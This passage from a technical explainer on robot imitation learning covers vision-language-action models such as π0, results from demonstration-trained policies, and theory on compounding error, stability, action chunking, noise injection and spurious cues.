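where τ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the clean chunk. They train the network to output the velocity v that leads from noise to data, A − ε. (The paper prints the difference the other way round, which would lead away from the data under its own rule for taking steps.) If the noise is −10 degrees and the recorded angle is 20, the target velocity is 30. To act, the software starts from random numbers and takes ten steps of

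A^(τ+0.1) = A^τ + 0.1 v

recalculating the velocity each time.

### Vision-language-action models

Zhao and colleagues trained an ACT network from scratch for each task. Each network had about 80 million weights and took around five hours to train on one graphics card. The one that put a shoe on a mannequin's foot was trained only on fifty recordings of that task. A *vision-language-action model* starts instead from a network already trained on images and text from the web, which can connect the word "mug" with pictures of mugs. Further training teaches it to output robot actions. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) traces this approach to RT-2, which showed that knowledge from the web could transfer to robot control, and to OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion weights. Both represented actions as bins and produced them one at a time, like words.

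π0, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, combines a web-trained network with chunks and flow matching. Black and colleagues began with PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with three billion weights, and added an "action expert" with 300 million new ones. PaliGemma's part processes two or three camera images and a command such as "fold the shirt". The action expert takes in the joint angles as well and turns noise into a chunk of 50 actions, for control at up to fifty actions a second.

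The company trained the model in two stages. Pre-training used about 10,000 hours of its own recordings, from seven robot set-ups and 68 broadly defined tasks, along with public datasets. The recordings were labelled with the name of the task and, often, a description of each stretch of about two seconds, such as "pick up the napkin". Laundry would have dominated the training data, so Black and colleagues weighted each combination of task and robot by n^0.43, where n is its number of samples. A combination with a hundred times as much data counts about seven times as much. To use one network for every robot, they represented each robot's joints and other moving parts with 18 numbers, filling unused places with zeros.

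The second stage, fine-tuning, used from 5 to more than 100 hours of carefully chosen recordings of a particular task. Black and colleagues argue that a model needs both these recordings and the larger, messier collection from the first stage. The chosen recordings show a fluent way to do the task but contain few mistakes, so a policy trained on them alone does not reliably recover from its own. The larger collection includes examples of recovering from mistakes.

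Pre-training on robot data helped more when new tasks resembled those in the pre-training data, and it sometimes doubled the score of the same design trained without it. When the task was to put a plastic container into a microwave, π0 did about as well as rival methods with five hours of demonstrations each, and much better with one hour each. Black and colleagues also found that π0 followed instructions much better than a version without web training, but that version was about a seventh of the size, so it is harder to say how much the web training contributed.

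Physical Intelligence released π0.5 in April 2025. It extends π0 to work in places that were not in the training data, which the company calls open-world generalisation. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a report on an entry in the BEHAVIOR contest for robots in simulated homes, describes the same basic design, which combines PaliGemma with a smaller action expert and flow matching. Engineers can also train models in this family to predict actions as discrete, word-like tokens alongside the continuous ones. The company published the code and weights for π0.5 in September 2025, and the top two entries in that year's BEHAVIOR contest used it. More than a year after its release, it is still a common starting point for other people's robots.

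### The models of 2026

Physical Intelligence released π0.7, its newest generalist model, in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, this single model matches the company's earlier specialist models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. The company had improved those specialists by reinforcement learning, so π0.7 no longer tests demonstration alone. It also folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate on a pair of industrial arms for which the company had no folding data, about as well as experienced teleoperators using those arms for the first time. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes this as a first sign that the model can recombine skills from different tasks. These are the company's own results.

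π0.7 also makes use of recordings that the cloning formula would handle badly. The formula treats every recorded action as equally worth copying, so engineers usually throw away slow or failed runs. Physical Intelligence labels them instead, which lets the model learn what a failed attempt looks like without treating it as an example of how to do the job.

Other developers have built much larger models or collected much more data. *ScaleVLA* (2026) presents a model with 552 billion weights, about 167 times as many as π0. Xiaomi trained a model on over 100,000 hours of real robot movement, ten times what Black and colleagues recorded, according to the title of a Xiaomi paper cited in *XPolicyLab* (2026). In November 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which it describes as a faster model for general-purpose robotics (*Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). *An Unexpected Robot Policy*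 also describes models that predict the next camera images along with the actions, and lists two company models, GEN-1.5 and Skild S1, that can work from a single demonstration of a new task. Model size and hours of data don't measure skill, though, and a developer's tests on its own robots can't show which model is strongest.

General-purpose AI models have also begun to control robots without this kind of training on robot recordings. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* used an agent based on GPT-6 Astra for 14 of its simulated tasks, because Astra could solve some tasks that the cloned policy could not. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* cautions that such models are still more reliable on some tasks than others. But Astra's success suggests that a web-trained model can supply some of what the demonstrations lack, at least in simulation, where the robot can take as long as it needs and its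 mistakes do no damage.

### What cloned policies can do

The older, smaller policies provide the clearest record of what robots can learn from demonstrations alone, because their developers reported the numbers of demonstrations, trials and successes for each task. The table gives results on real robots from Zhao and colleagues (ACT) and Chi and colleagues (diffusion), who each tested their own methods.

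| Task | Method | Demonstrations | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a battery into a remote control | ACT | 50 | 24 of 25 |
| Put a shoe on a mannequin's foot and fasten it | ACT | 50 | 23 of 25 |
| Open a zip-lock bag | ACT | 50 | 22 of 25 |
| Open a small condiment cup | ACT | 50 | 21 of 25 |
| Cut a piece of tape and hang it on a box | ACT | 50 | 16 of 25 |
| Thread a velcro cable tie | ACT | 100 | 5 of 25 |
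| Push a T-shaped block into place | Diffusion | 136 | 19 of 20 |
| Turn a mug upside down, handle to the left | Diffusion | 250 | 18 of 20 |
| Unroll a mat with two arms | Diffusion | 162 | 15 of 20 |
| Fold a shirt | Diffusion | 284 | 15 of 20 |
| Turn the crank of an egg beater | Diffusion | 210 | 11 of 20 |

Fifty demonstrations for ACT contain about ten minutes of recorded movement but take up to an hour to collect, including resets and mistakes. The arms that put on the shoe are accurate only to within 5 to 8 millimetres, so the policy has to correct their movements using camera images. None of the four earlier methods that Zhao and colleagues tried got past the first stage of the battery task or the bag task. A mixture-based policy failed every trial with the mug.

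These tasks involve skills that would be very hard to program. As the battery goes in, a spring pushes the remote control away, so one gripper has to hold the remote down while the other presses the battery into place. An engineer would need a model of the spring, the friction and the flex of the plastic to plan this. The operator held the remote down, and the policy learned to do the same. Tsuji and colleagues call this kind of skill tacit knowledge, and they include fine adjustments of force and position in what robots learn from demonstrations.

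Policies also learn timing. In another test by Chi and colleagues, the robot had to hold a ladle still while thick tomato sauce filled it, lift it, and pour the sauce onto pizza dough. The mixture-based policy failed to lift the full ladle in 15 of 20 trials, while the diffusion policy succeeded 79% of the time. In a related task, the robot spread the sauce in a spiral, a technique taken from human chefs, and covered 77% of the dough, while a person covered 79%.

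Grip depends more on what the teacher could feel. An expert demonstrating the egg beater without force feedback failed all ten attempts, often by pulling the handle off or losing hold of it, but succeeded every time with feedback. The policy trained on those recordings succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, and losing the crank handle was one of its main failures.

Black and colleagues fine-tuned π0 for the longest tasks, which take between 5 and 20 minutes: folding crumpled laundry from a bin, packing eggs, assembling a cardboard box and clearing a lunch table. Some tasks have steps that must be done in order. To clear a dirty plate, the robot has to pick it up, shake the rubbish into the bin and then put the plate with the dishes. For some tasks, a second model broke the job into short commands. Across ten trials per task, π0 averaged more than half of the available points on every task. The scores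 give credit for partly finished work, so they are not success rates, and the company that developed π0 ran the tests itself.

Cloned policies can also do more than replay demonstrations. When Chi and colleagues moved the T-shaped block after the robot had finished pushing it, the robot went back and pushed it into place again. In the mug task, it picked up mugs that it had dropped. Nobody had demonstrated either recovery, so the robot presumably assembled them from pieces of ordinary demonstrations.

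There were few trials, so nineteen successes in twenty are compatible with a true rate from about 75% to nearly 100%. The test conditions were also close to those of the recordings. In the ACT tests, the main object started somewhere along a 15-centimetre line. Even so, the failures followed patterns. In the cable tie task, 92% of trials got the tie off the table, but only 40% got through the second stage and 20% through the third. With the mat, failures usually began with a missed first grasp. The policy struggled to correct itself, and the robot got stuck repeating the same movement.

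## Why small errors grow once the robot acts alone

A policy can't get stuck repeating a movement during training, because the next image always comes from the recordings, whatever the policy outputs. On the robot, the output moves the arm, which changes the next image. If a command leaves the gripper a centimetre too far to the left, the camera shows the mug from an angle that the owner never recorded, so the next command is likely to be a little worse.

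Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced the problem to supervised learning's normal assumption that test examples come from the same source as the training examples. This assumption holds when a network sorts photographs, but a policy breaks it because its own actions influence what it observes next. The result is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the recordings and those the robot meets. This leads to *compounding error*, in which each small mistake takes the robot into less familiar situations and makes the next mistake more likely. A low error on fresh recordings therefore indicates only that the policy does well in situations the demonstrator would get into.

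### One error in a hundred steps

Suppose a task has T steps, and at each step the policy has a probability ε of choosing a wrong action if it has made no mistakes so far. If the robot always gets back on course by the next step, an average of εT steps go wrong. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that is one step.

Now suppose that the robot never recovers. The probability that its first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), since it has to get through t − 1 steps without one. It then loses all T − t + 1 remaining steps, including the current one. Adding up the possibilities from t = 1 to t = T gives the average loss:

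Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (T − t + 1) = T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T) / ε

With the same numbers, the chance of finishing without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The average loss is 100 − 99 × 0.634, or about 37 steps. (The two figures match because εT is 1 here, which brings both close to 1/e.)

The chance that the robot has gone wrong by step t is at most εt. Adding this up over all T steps gives at most εT(T + 1)/2, so the loss grows with the square of T until it approaches T, the most the robot can lose. This growth is clearest when errors are rare. With ε = 0.001, the robot loses 4.9 steps on average in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, nearly four times as many. If the robot recovered instantly, the loss would only double, from 0.1 to 0.2 steps.

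Ross and Bagnell proved that if a policy errs with probability ε in the demonstrator's own situations, it does worse than the demonstrator by at most εT² over a task of T steps. The loss is smaller in most real tasks, and it depends partly on whether the robot can correct its mistakes. The robot that pushed the T-shaped block could go back and push it again, but a robot that drops a wine glass can't repair it.

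### When no algorithm can do better

The bound does not show whether cloning itself causes the loss. Ross and Bagnell gave an example in which a policy with error rate ε loses performance in proportion to εT². But Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that cloning would master that example after a single demonstration, so they looked for a task that is hard for every algorithm.

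In one task with S possible situations, the demonstrator's action leads to a new situation chosen at random, while any other action leads to a dead end where the robot earns nothing for the rest of the run. One situation is common, and each of the others comes up with probability 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of demonstrations. There is therefore more than a one-in-three chance that the demonstrations never show a particular rare situation at a particular step. A robot that meets a missing situation can only guess, so its error rate is at least proportional to S/N. Because it cannot leave the dead end, its loss is at least proportional to ST²/N, where T is the number of steps in a run.

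Cloning matches this limit up to a constant factor, so no other algorithm can do much better in the worst case, even if it can consult the demonstrator while the robot acts. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced DAgger, the best known of these interactive algorithms. DAgger asks the demonstrator what to do in situations the policy reaches, but the answers don't help in situations the robot can't recover from.

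Knowing how the world responds to each action helps. Rajaraman and colleagues describe an algorithm for a robot with an accurate simulator, which splits the recordings into two halves. In any situation that appears in the first half, the robot copies the demonstrator. Elsewhere, it uses the simulator to choose actions that reach the same places about as often as the demonstrator does in the second half. This reduces the growth from T² to at most T^1.5, which could mean a tenfold improvement for a task of 100 steps, ignoring constants. But for long tasks, finding the best policy of this kind exactly can take an impractical amount of computation.

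### Counting runs instead of steps

The quadratic bound comes from counting errors step by step. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead analysed whole runs, for cloning with the *logarithmic loss*. This loss is the negative of the sum of log-probabilities in the cloning formula, so lower is better.

In the simplest case, the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and the training software chooses from a list of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's own. The logarithmic loss is infinite for a policy that gives zero probability to any recorded action. If every candidate also always picks the same action in the same situation, the chosen policy must match every recorded step. A candidate that would depart from the demonstrator at some point in a fifth of all runs has a 0.8^50 chance of matching fifty recorded runs,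 or about one in 70,000. Even with 1,000 such candidates, the chance that any of them matches all fifty is below 1.5%. These probabilities are the same whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

This result doesn't contradict that of Rajaraman and colleagues, because they make different assumptions. They let the demonstrator follow a different rule at every step, so knowing what she does in a situation at step 5 doesn't help predict what she will do in the same situation at step 50. A candidate policy then consists of T separate rules, so the logarithm of the number of candidates grows in proportion to T. They also let the robot earn up to one point per step, so the largest total reward grows in proportion to T as well. Together, these two factors of T give T². The table shows Foster and colleagues' upper limits on the average loss, leaving out constants. R is the largest total reward for a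 run, M is the number of candidate policies, and m is the number of candidate rules for a single step.

| | One rule for the whole run | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R | R log M / N | T R log m / N |
| Up to one point per step (R = T) | T log M / N | T² log m / N |

A neural network normally uses the same weights at every step, so the middle column better describes a cloned policy. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning expert programs trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated walking task and an Atari game. After they rescaled the reward so that the length of a run did not affect it, longer runs did not make the cloned policies worse, and slightly improved them in the game.

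The owner's kitchen fits these assumptions less well. One assumption is that the candidate policies include the owner's own, but she may have left a mug alone because she knew someone was coming back for it, and no policy that works from camera images can reliably reproduce that choice. She also doesn't always do the same thing in the same situation. Foster and colleagues show that when demonstrators vary and the robot earns points at every step, the loss can again grow with T² unless mistakes are easy to recover from. They accept that cloned policies are probably unstable in practice, and think the usual theoretical assumptions are often too coarse to explain why.

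### Almost right is not the same as right

All these results depend on the policy choosing exactly the demonstrator's action. It can do this when the action is a chess move or a word, but a joint angle can take any value in a range. If the owner's command was 42 degrees and the policy outputs 42.003, that still counts as an error, and the policy will make one at practically every step. That makes ε equal to 1 and the bound εT² useless.

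*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that more data doesn't solve this. In one simple case, n examples are enough to reduce the typical error to about 1/n, but the chance of matching a new value exactly is still zero. Sorting the angles into bins makes exact matches possible again but introduces rounding errors, which can also grow. We therefore need to know how the size of an error changes from step to step.

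Control engineers call a system *stable* if the effect of a disturbance fades, as when someone nudges a marble in a bowl. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong version of this condition. They take any two runs of the same system, with states x and x′ and commands u and u′, and require that

‖x_(t+1) − x′_(t+1)‖ ≤ Cρ^t ‖x_1 − x′_1‖ + Σ Cρ^(t−k) ‖u_k − u′_k‖

where the sum runs over the steps k from 1 to t, C is a constant and ρ is less than 1. Every difference between the runs therefore matters less and less as time passes. A system is *open-loop* stable if this holds when it carries out a fixed list of commands without looking at the results. It is *closed-loop* stable, with a particular policy in control, if it holds while that policy reacts to what it observes.

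If a system is stable both on its own and with the expert in control, imitating the expert might seem safe. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that it need not be. They construct a family of tasks that are stable in both senses, with smooth dynamics and a smooth expert that never varies. A policy can learn to predict the expert's actions with a small average error e. But for any training method, there is a task in the family where the error on the robot is at least proportional to

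1.05^T · e

until it reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

This result applies to every policy that changes smoothly with the state, ignores the past, and adds the same random noise everywhere, if it adds any. A network trained with squared error is usually such a policy. Better training methods, including those that infer the expert's goal from the recordings alone, don't help if they still produce such a policy and the robot gets no practice.

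### Two systems with identical demonstrations

The core of the construction is a pair of systems, each with a state of two numbers, x and y, and two commands, u and v. Setting the one free parameter to 0.4 gives:

- System A: next x = 1.4x + 0.6y + u, and next y = −0.6x + 0.2y + v
- System B: next x = −0.9x + 0.6y + u, and next y = 0.2y + v

Without commands, both systems settle at zero. In system A, the factor 1.4 alone would make x grow, but y counteracts that growth. The expert for A sends u = −1.4x − 0.6y and v = 0.6x, and the expert for B sends u = 0.9x − 0.6y and v = 0. Each expert brings x to zero in one step.

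Now suppose that all the demonstrations start with x = 0. Both experts keep it there by sending u = −0.6y and v = 0, so the recordings from the two systems are identical. The robot learns to send −0.6y but has to make up its own response to x, say u = ax − 0.6y. Unfortunately, the part that it copied cancels the effect of y on x, which was what kept system A stable. What remains is

next x = (1.4 + a)x in system A, and next x = (a − 0.9)x in system B.

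The right value of a is −1.4 in A and 0.9 in B. The best compromise, −0.25, makes any deviation grow by 15% at every step in either system, so a deviation of 0.001 grows to more than 1 in fifty steps.

The full construction also produces the first deviation. Half of the runs start in another region, where the expert's command follows a curve that the robot cannot learn perfectly from a finite number of examples. The robot therefore lands slightly to one side of x = 0, the expert's exact landing point.

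This system is artificial, but it illustrates a problem with skilled demonstrators, who stay on course so well that they never show how to get back to it. It also shows that the error on recordings can be misleading. When Simchowitz and colleagues cloned the expert in a simulation of this system, the error on fresh recordings fell during training while the robot's performance got worse. Random commands worked better than any learned policy, because the system is stable when left alone and the random commands did not keep pushing it in the same direction.

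A robot that knew its own dynamics would avoid the trap, since it could rule out any policy that makes deviations grow. A policy with memory could also avoid it by observing how the system responded to its first command. Randomness that depends on the state can help too. In the simulation, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary cloning, even though each situation had only one right action. This advantage would be separate from the policy's ability to represent several routes, but Simchowitz and colleagues describe the evidence for it as preliminary.

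None of these tricks is enough in general if the system is unstable without active control, like a robot balancing on two legs. For such systems with enough dimensions, Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which the error of any policy learned only from the expert's normal runs grows as 2^T, up to a ceiling. Data can prevent this if the expert's runs are spread widely enough around the usual course. The error on the robot is then at most proportional to T times the error on the recordings, even with ordinary cloning.

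### Why it can help to look less often

One explanation for the success of action chunks is that the policy makes fewer decisions. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) give another in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. If a system is stable on its own, the policy's reactions may make errors grow, and reacting less often gives those errors time to fade.

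Suppose the robot is in system A above but has learned the response for system B, and it starts with x = 1 and y = 0. If it reacts at every step, x grows by a factor of 2.3 each time and reaches about 17 million after twenty steps. If it works in chunks of twenty steps, it sends one command of u = 0.9, which would bring x to zero in system B, and then sends nothing for nineteen steps. The command is wrong for system A, so x climbs to about 3.1, but it falls to about 0.4 by the end of the chunk. The next chunk reduces it further. Chunks of ten would be too short, because x would still be 1.8 at the end of the first one and would keep growing from chunk to chunk.

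Zhang and colleagues prove that if the chunks are long enough, the error on the robot is at most a constant times the error on the recordings, however long the task. The proof assumes that the system is open-loop stable and that the planned actions would also be stable in the system the policy has implicitly learned, even if that system is the wrong one. The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system, so fairly short chunks may be enough. The proof applies only if the robot carries out the whole chunk, so it doesn't cover a robot that predicts twenty actions but looks again after the first.

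A robot arm can often meet the stability condition because the policy outputs target positions and a fast low-level controller moves the gripper towards them. If something knocks the gripper aside, the controller brings it back. However, the condition applies to the whole state, including the objects, and the controller can't bring back a mug that has rolled off the table.

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained an expert program on a difficult simulated task, hanging up a tool, and recorded 100 of its runs. The policies cloned from these runs received the exact state instead of camera images. Carrying out slightly more actions per chunk greatly improved their success rate, while the number of actions predicted per chunk mattered much less. The expert never paused and always did the same thing in the same state, so the improvement cannot have come from better handling of pauses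 or multiple routes, though chunks may help with those too. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is not open-loop stable, adding chunks alone made performance much worse.

### Disturbing the expert

The other remedy changes the recordings. While the expert demonstrates, software adds random noise to each command before it reaches the motors, but saves the expert's original command:

carried out: u + σz; recorded: u

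Here z is random and σ sets the size of the noise. The noise keeps pushing the system slightly off course, so the recordings show how the expert brings it back. In the example with two systems, even a small push away from x = 0 would show whether the expert responds with −1.4x or 0.9x.

This method works even if the system isn't stable on its own, as long as the expert keeps it stable and both the dynamics and the policies are smooth. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error on the robot then grows at most in proportion to T, instead of exponentially. They mix noisy runs with normal ones, half and half in the main result, because training on noisy runs alone can leave a lasting error that grows with the noise. Including normal runs lets engineers use fairly strong noise.

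Random noise of the same strength in every direction is enough. Mistakes and noise both enter the system through the commands, so both push the state furthest in the directions where the system amplifies disturbances. The robot most needs examples of corrections in those directions, and the noisy runs contain the most information about them. Because the noise doesn't need to resemble the robot's mistakes, engineers can collect all the data before they train anything.

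The experiments used HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, again with programs as experts. Adding noise worked about as well as DAgger and DART, which both collect data in several rounds. DART, which Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017, also disturbs the expert, but adjusts the noise based on the current policy's errors. On the humanoid, the simple noise was more reliable than either method. Recording the clean commands was essential. On HalfCheetah, where each command runs from −1 to 1, strong noise shifted the commands by about 0.4. Policies trained on the clean commands improved, while those trained on noisy ones failed badly.

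It is harder to say how well this would work with a person. Engineers could shake the robot's arm slightly while the owner steers it with a leader arm, and record only what her own arm does. But she would need time to notice and correct each push, which the expert programs did not. Zhang and colleagues warn that such noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots. Their proof also assumes smooth dynamics, and grasping is often not smooth, since a finger that is a few millimetres off can knock a mug over instead of going through its handle.

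## When demonstrations leave many variables unspecified

Even if a robot copied its owner perfectly in every situation she recorded, her recordings would not determine how it acts in other situations. This is called *underspecification*, which means that many policies fit the same demonstrations but act differently elsewhere. For example, two policies could match all fifty of her runs but handle a glass mug or a full rack differently.

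### Nearly ten million kitchens

Suppose ten variables matter when the robot clears a mug: where the mug is, which way its handle points, what it is made of, what is in it, what is next to it, how full the rack is, whether the dishes in the rack are clean, who is nearby, the lighting and the camera position. If each variable has five possible values, there are 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations. Recording each combination once, at thirty seconds a run, would take more than nine years without a break.

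Fifty runs cover at most fifty combinations, which leaves at least 9,765,575 uncovered. Even if the robot had only two options in each combination, to take the mug or leave it, at least 2^9,765,575 rules would agree with all fifty runs. Which of these rules training produces depends on the network's design, its earlier training and chance, such as the random starting weights.

The owner might instead vary one thing at a time. She would record her usual kitchen, then set each variable to its other four values while leaving the rest alone, which takes 1 + 10 × 4 = 41 conditions. That is enough if every variable makes its own separate contribution to the action:

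action = a₀ + c₁(v₁) + c₂(v₂) + … + c₁₀(v₁₀)

Here a₀ is the command for one joint in the usual kitchen, and cᵢ(vᵢ) is the correction for setting variable i to the value vᵢ. The formula has 41 unknown numbers, so 41 conditions are enough to determine them.

But variables can interact. Suppose the mug's handle usually points right and the owner reaches from the right. When the handle points left, she reaches from the left. A wine glass to the left of the mug needs no correction on its own, because she still reaches from the right. If the handle points left and the glass is there too, adding the two corrections makes the gripper reach from the left and hit the glass. The owner would have moved the glass first, which neither recording shows. Covering every pair of changes takes another 45 × 16 = 720 conditions, and covering every trio takes 7,680 more.

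Even in a recorded situation, a single run shows only one acceptable action. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) had two expert driving programs repeat the same hard-braking scenario in a simulator. The programs braked at markedly different points. One drove at identical speeds in all three runs, while the other's speed varied by about 3 metres per second between runs. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues therefore train their system to imitate only the path and to score a range of speeds for safety.

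Demonstrations can leave a variable unspecified because nobody recorded the relevant situation, because something in the recordings causes the robot to learn the wrong thing, or because the demonstrator knew something the robot's sensors cannot detect. Extra recordings help much more with some of these causes than with others.

### More kitchens or more repetitions

Missing situations are a problem of coverage, and the obvious remedy is to record more demonstrations, either in the same kitchen or in more kitchens. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) compared these two options using over 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 trials on real robots. People used the handheld gripper of Chi and colleagues to record two tasks, pouring water into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its mat. In the main experiment, they worked in 32 places, with a different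 bottle or mouse in each. The researchers trained diffusion policies on subsets of these data and tested them in eight new places with new objects.

Testers gave each trial a score from 0 to 1. The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law,

1 − score = β X^α

where X is the number of place-object pairs in the training data, and β and the negative exponent α come from fitting the results. Repetition had no such steady effect. With 8 pairs, scores stopped improving at about 400 demonstrations, with 16 pairs at 800, and with 32 pairs at 1,600. In each case that is fifty per pair, so the owner's fifty runs in one kitchen are about as many as are worth recording there, at least for tasks of this difficulty.

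With 32 pairs, the policies succeeded in 85% of pouring trials and 92.5% of mouse trials. Four people then spent one afternoon recording demonstrations of two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Policies trained on those recordings succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials in new places.

These results are surprisingly good, because thirty-two places are a tiny sample of the possible combinations. Each new place changes many variables at once, including some that nobody would have thought to list. But a sample this small will miss uncommon things. If something turns up in one kitchen in a hundred, there is a 72% chance that none of 32 kitchens has it, and the eight test kitchens will probably lack it too. This problem is more serious for rare events on the road. The power law also means that the last few per cent of improvement require much more data. The researchers predict from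 their fit that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs for a score of 0.99, which is 37 times as many as they had, to reduce the shortfall from about 7% to 1%. They fitted the curve to only six points and have not tested the prediction.

### The brake light and the copycat

A *spurious cue* accompanies the right action in the recordings but isn't a reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One policy is trained on images that include the dashboard, and another on the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well. On the road, the policy trained on masked images brakes for pedestrians, but the other brakes only if the light is already on, and the light stays off until the car brakes.

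Testing on fresh recordings won't expose this mistake, because the light and the braking go together in those as well. The link breaks only when the policy takes over from the driver. De Haan and colleagues tested this on simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the policy's observations. In Pong, the policy with this extra information predicted the expert's moves better but played worse.

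They also cite driving results by Wang and colleagues in the near-photorealistic video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4. The averages vary a lot between runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. De Haan and colleagues report that adding history also made cloned policies worse in earlier driving research.

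Giving a policy its recent history as input is risky because people mostly keep doing what they were doing. Suppose a car waits thirty seconds at a red light and the software records ten actions a second. In 299 of the 300 recorded moments, the right action is the same as the one before. A policy that always repeats its last action is therefore right 99.7% of the time, but it doesn't drive off when the light turns green. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the *copycat problem*. The robot arm that freezes after learning from an operator's pauses has a similar fault.

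To find out which cues matter, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of them:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

X is the list of cues, G is a list of ones and zeros that switches each cue on or off, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item. Ten cues give 2^10 = 1,024 subsets, and training switches among them at random. The researchers then either ask the expert what to do in the situations where the robot's action depends most on the subset, or let the robot act with different subsets and see which earn more reward. A linear regression estimates how much each cue helps, assuming that the cues contribute separately, the same assumption that made 41 conditions enough.

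Both versions need something beyond the recordings. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) present a method that needs neither the expert's answers nor rewards. It relies on engineers choosing how a run starts, which they can usually do. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never discards a cue the expert used, and that varying the start lets it discard more of the false ones. They applied it to two simple control systems. The copycat paper's method needs only recordings, but it assumes in advance that the previous action is the false cue.

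*Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), by the research group KE:SAI, describes two shortcuts that driving policies still take. A policy that receives the car's speed as input tends to maintain that speed, so it brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. A policy that receives target points along the route tends to steer toward them, even when a point lies off the road. KE:SAI first trains the network to interpret images, then adds the speed in a second stage and the target points in a third. In the third stage, the software removes each of the three points with a probability of 91%, so the policy has to drive without any in about 75% (0.91³) of the examples. KE:SAI found that this order works better than supplying the points from the start with the same amount of computing.

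### When the camera position gives the task away

Larger datasets can contain more shortcuts. The laboratories that contributed to the pooled dataset Open X-Embodiment each had their own cameras, tables and tasks, so a policy can learn to recognise the laboratory from the background and do what people usually did there. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to test three policies trained on this dataset. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a Coke can, a task from a different laboratory's recordings.

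Xing and colleagues calculate how much the setting gives away in a simplified case, with two sets of recordings of equal size that have no task and no camera position in common:

shared information = 4 / (C + 4)

The result runs from 0, when the camera position is no help in predicting the task, to 1, when the task can be predicted exactly from it. C adds up the variety of tasks and of camera positions within each set, measured in bits. If each set has one task and one camera position, C is 0 and the result is 1. If each set has four equally common tasks and four equally common positions, C is 8 and the result is 1/3.

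The researchers reproduced the extreme case on a real robot arm by fine-tuning π0 on one object filmed from one side and another filmed from the other side. When they asked for the second object with the camera on the first side, the robot went for the first object. It succeeded in 20% of trials with swapped combinations, although π0 had already trained on far more robot data than the experiment added.

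### What the teacher knew

Hidden information is the hardest cause to remedy with recordings. Suppose the owner leaves 20% of mugs because she knows someone is coming back for them, and these mugs look just like the rest. The cloning formula then leads to a policy that takes each mug with a probability of 80%, and more recordings would only make that figure more exact. The policy takes a mug it should leave in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of cases and leaves a mug it should take in another 16%, so it is wrong 32% of the time. A policy that took every mug would be wrong only 20% of the time.

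In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such knowledge in driving. Researchers often train simulated cars to copy an expert program that reads the exact position and speed of every vehicle and pedestrian from the simulator. The learner has only cameras and other sensors. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the recording shows a car braking for no visible reason. The expert can also cut in closely ahead of another car because it knows that car's exact speed, while a learner copying the manoeuvre has to guess that speed.

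In this experiment, Nguyen and colleagues restricted the expert and left the learner's sensors unchanged. The restricted expert ignores pedestrians and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room when turning across traffic. The researchers trained the same learner on equal amounts of data from the original and restricted experts. On routes of about two kilometres, switching to the restricted expert raised the learner's driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for infractions, from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100. On very short routes, the score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. Both experts scored 73 on the longer routes, so the learner's improvement came from teaching that suited its sensors rather than from better driving by the expert.

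The expert also had the whole route, while the learner received only a single target point. If that point was in the next lane, the learner steered toward it regardless of traffic. Adding the previous and following points raised the score slightly. Changing the network so that it processed the target together with the scene, instead of adding the target at the end, raised the score more.

None of this makes up for gaps in the training data. A later version of the learner scored 14.7 on a related measure in a town it had trained on, but only 4.0 when Nguyen and colleagues left that town out of training.

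Engineers can stop a program from using information it has, but this is harder with a person. The owner could teleoperate the robot while looking only at its camera images. She wouldn't see anything the cameras miss, but she would still remember whose tea it is. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their approach works for human demonstrations.

### Moving the camera, moving the mug

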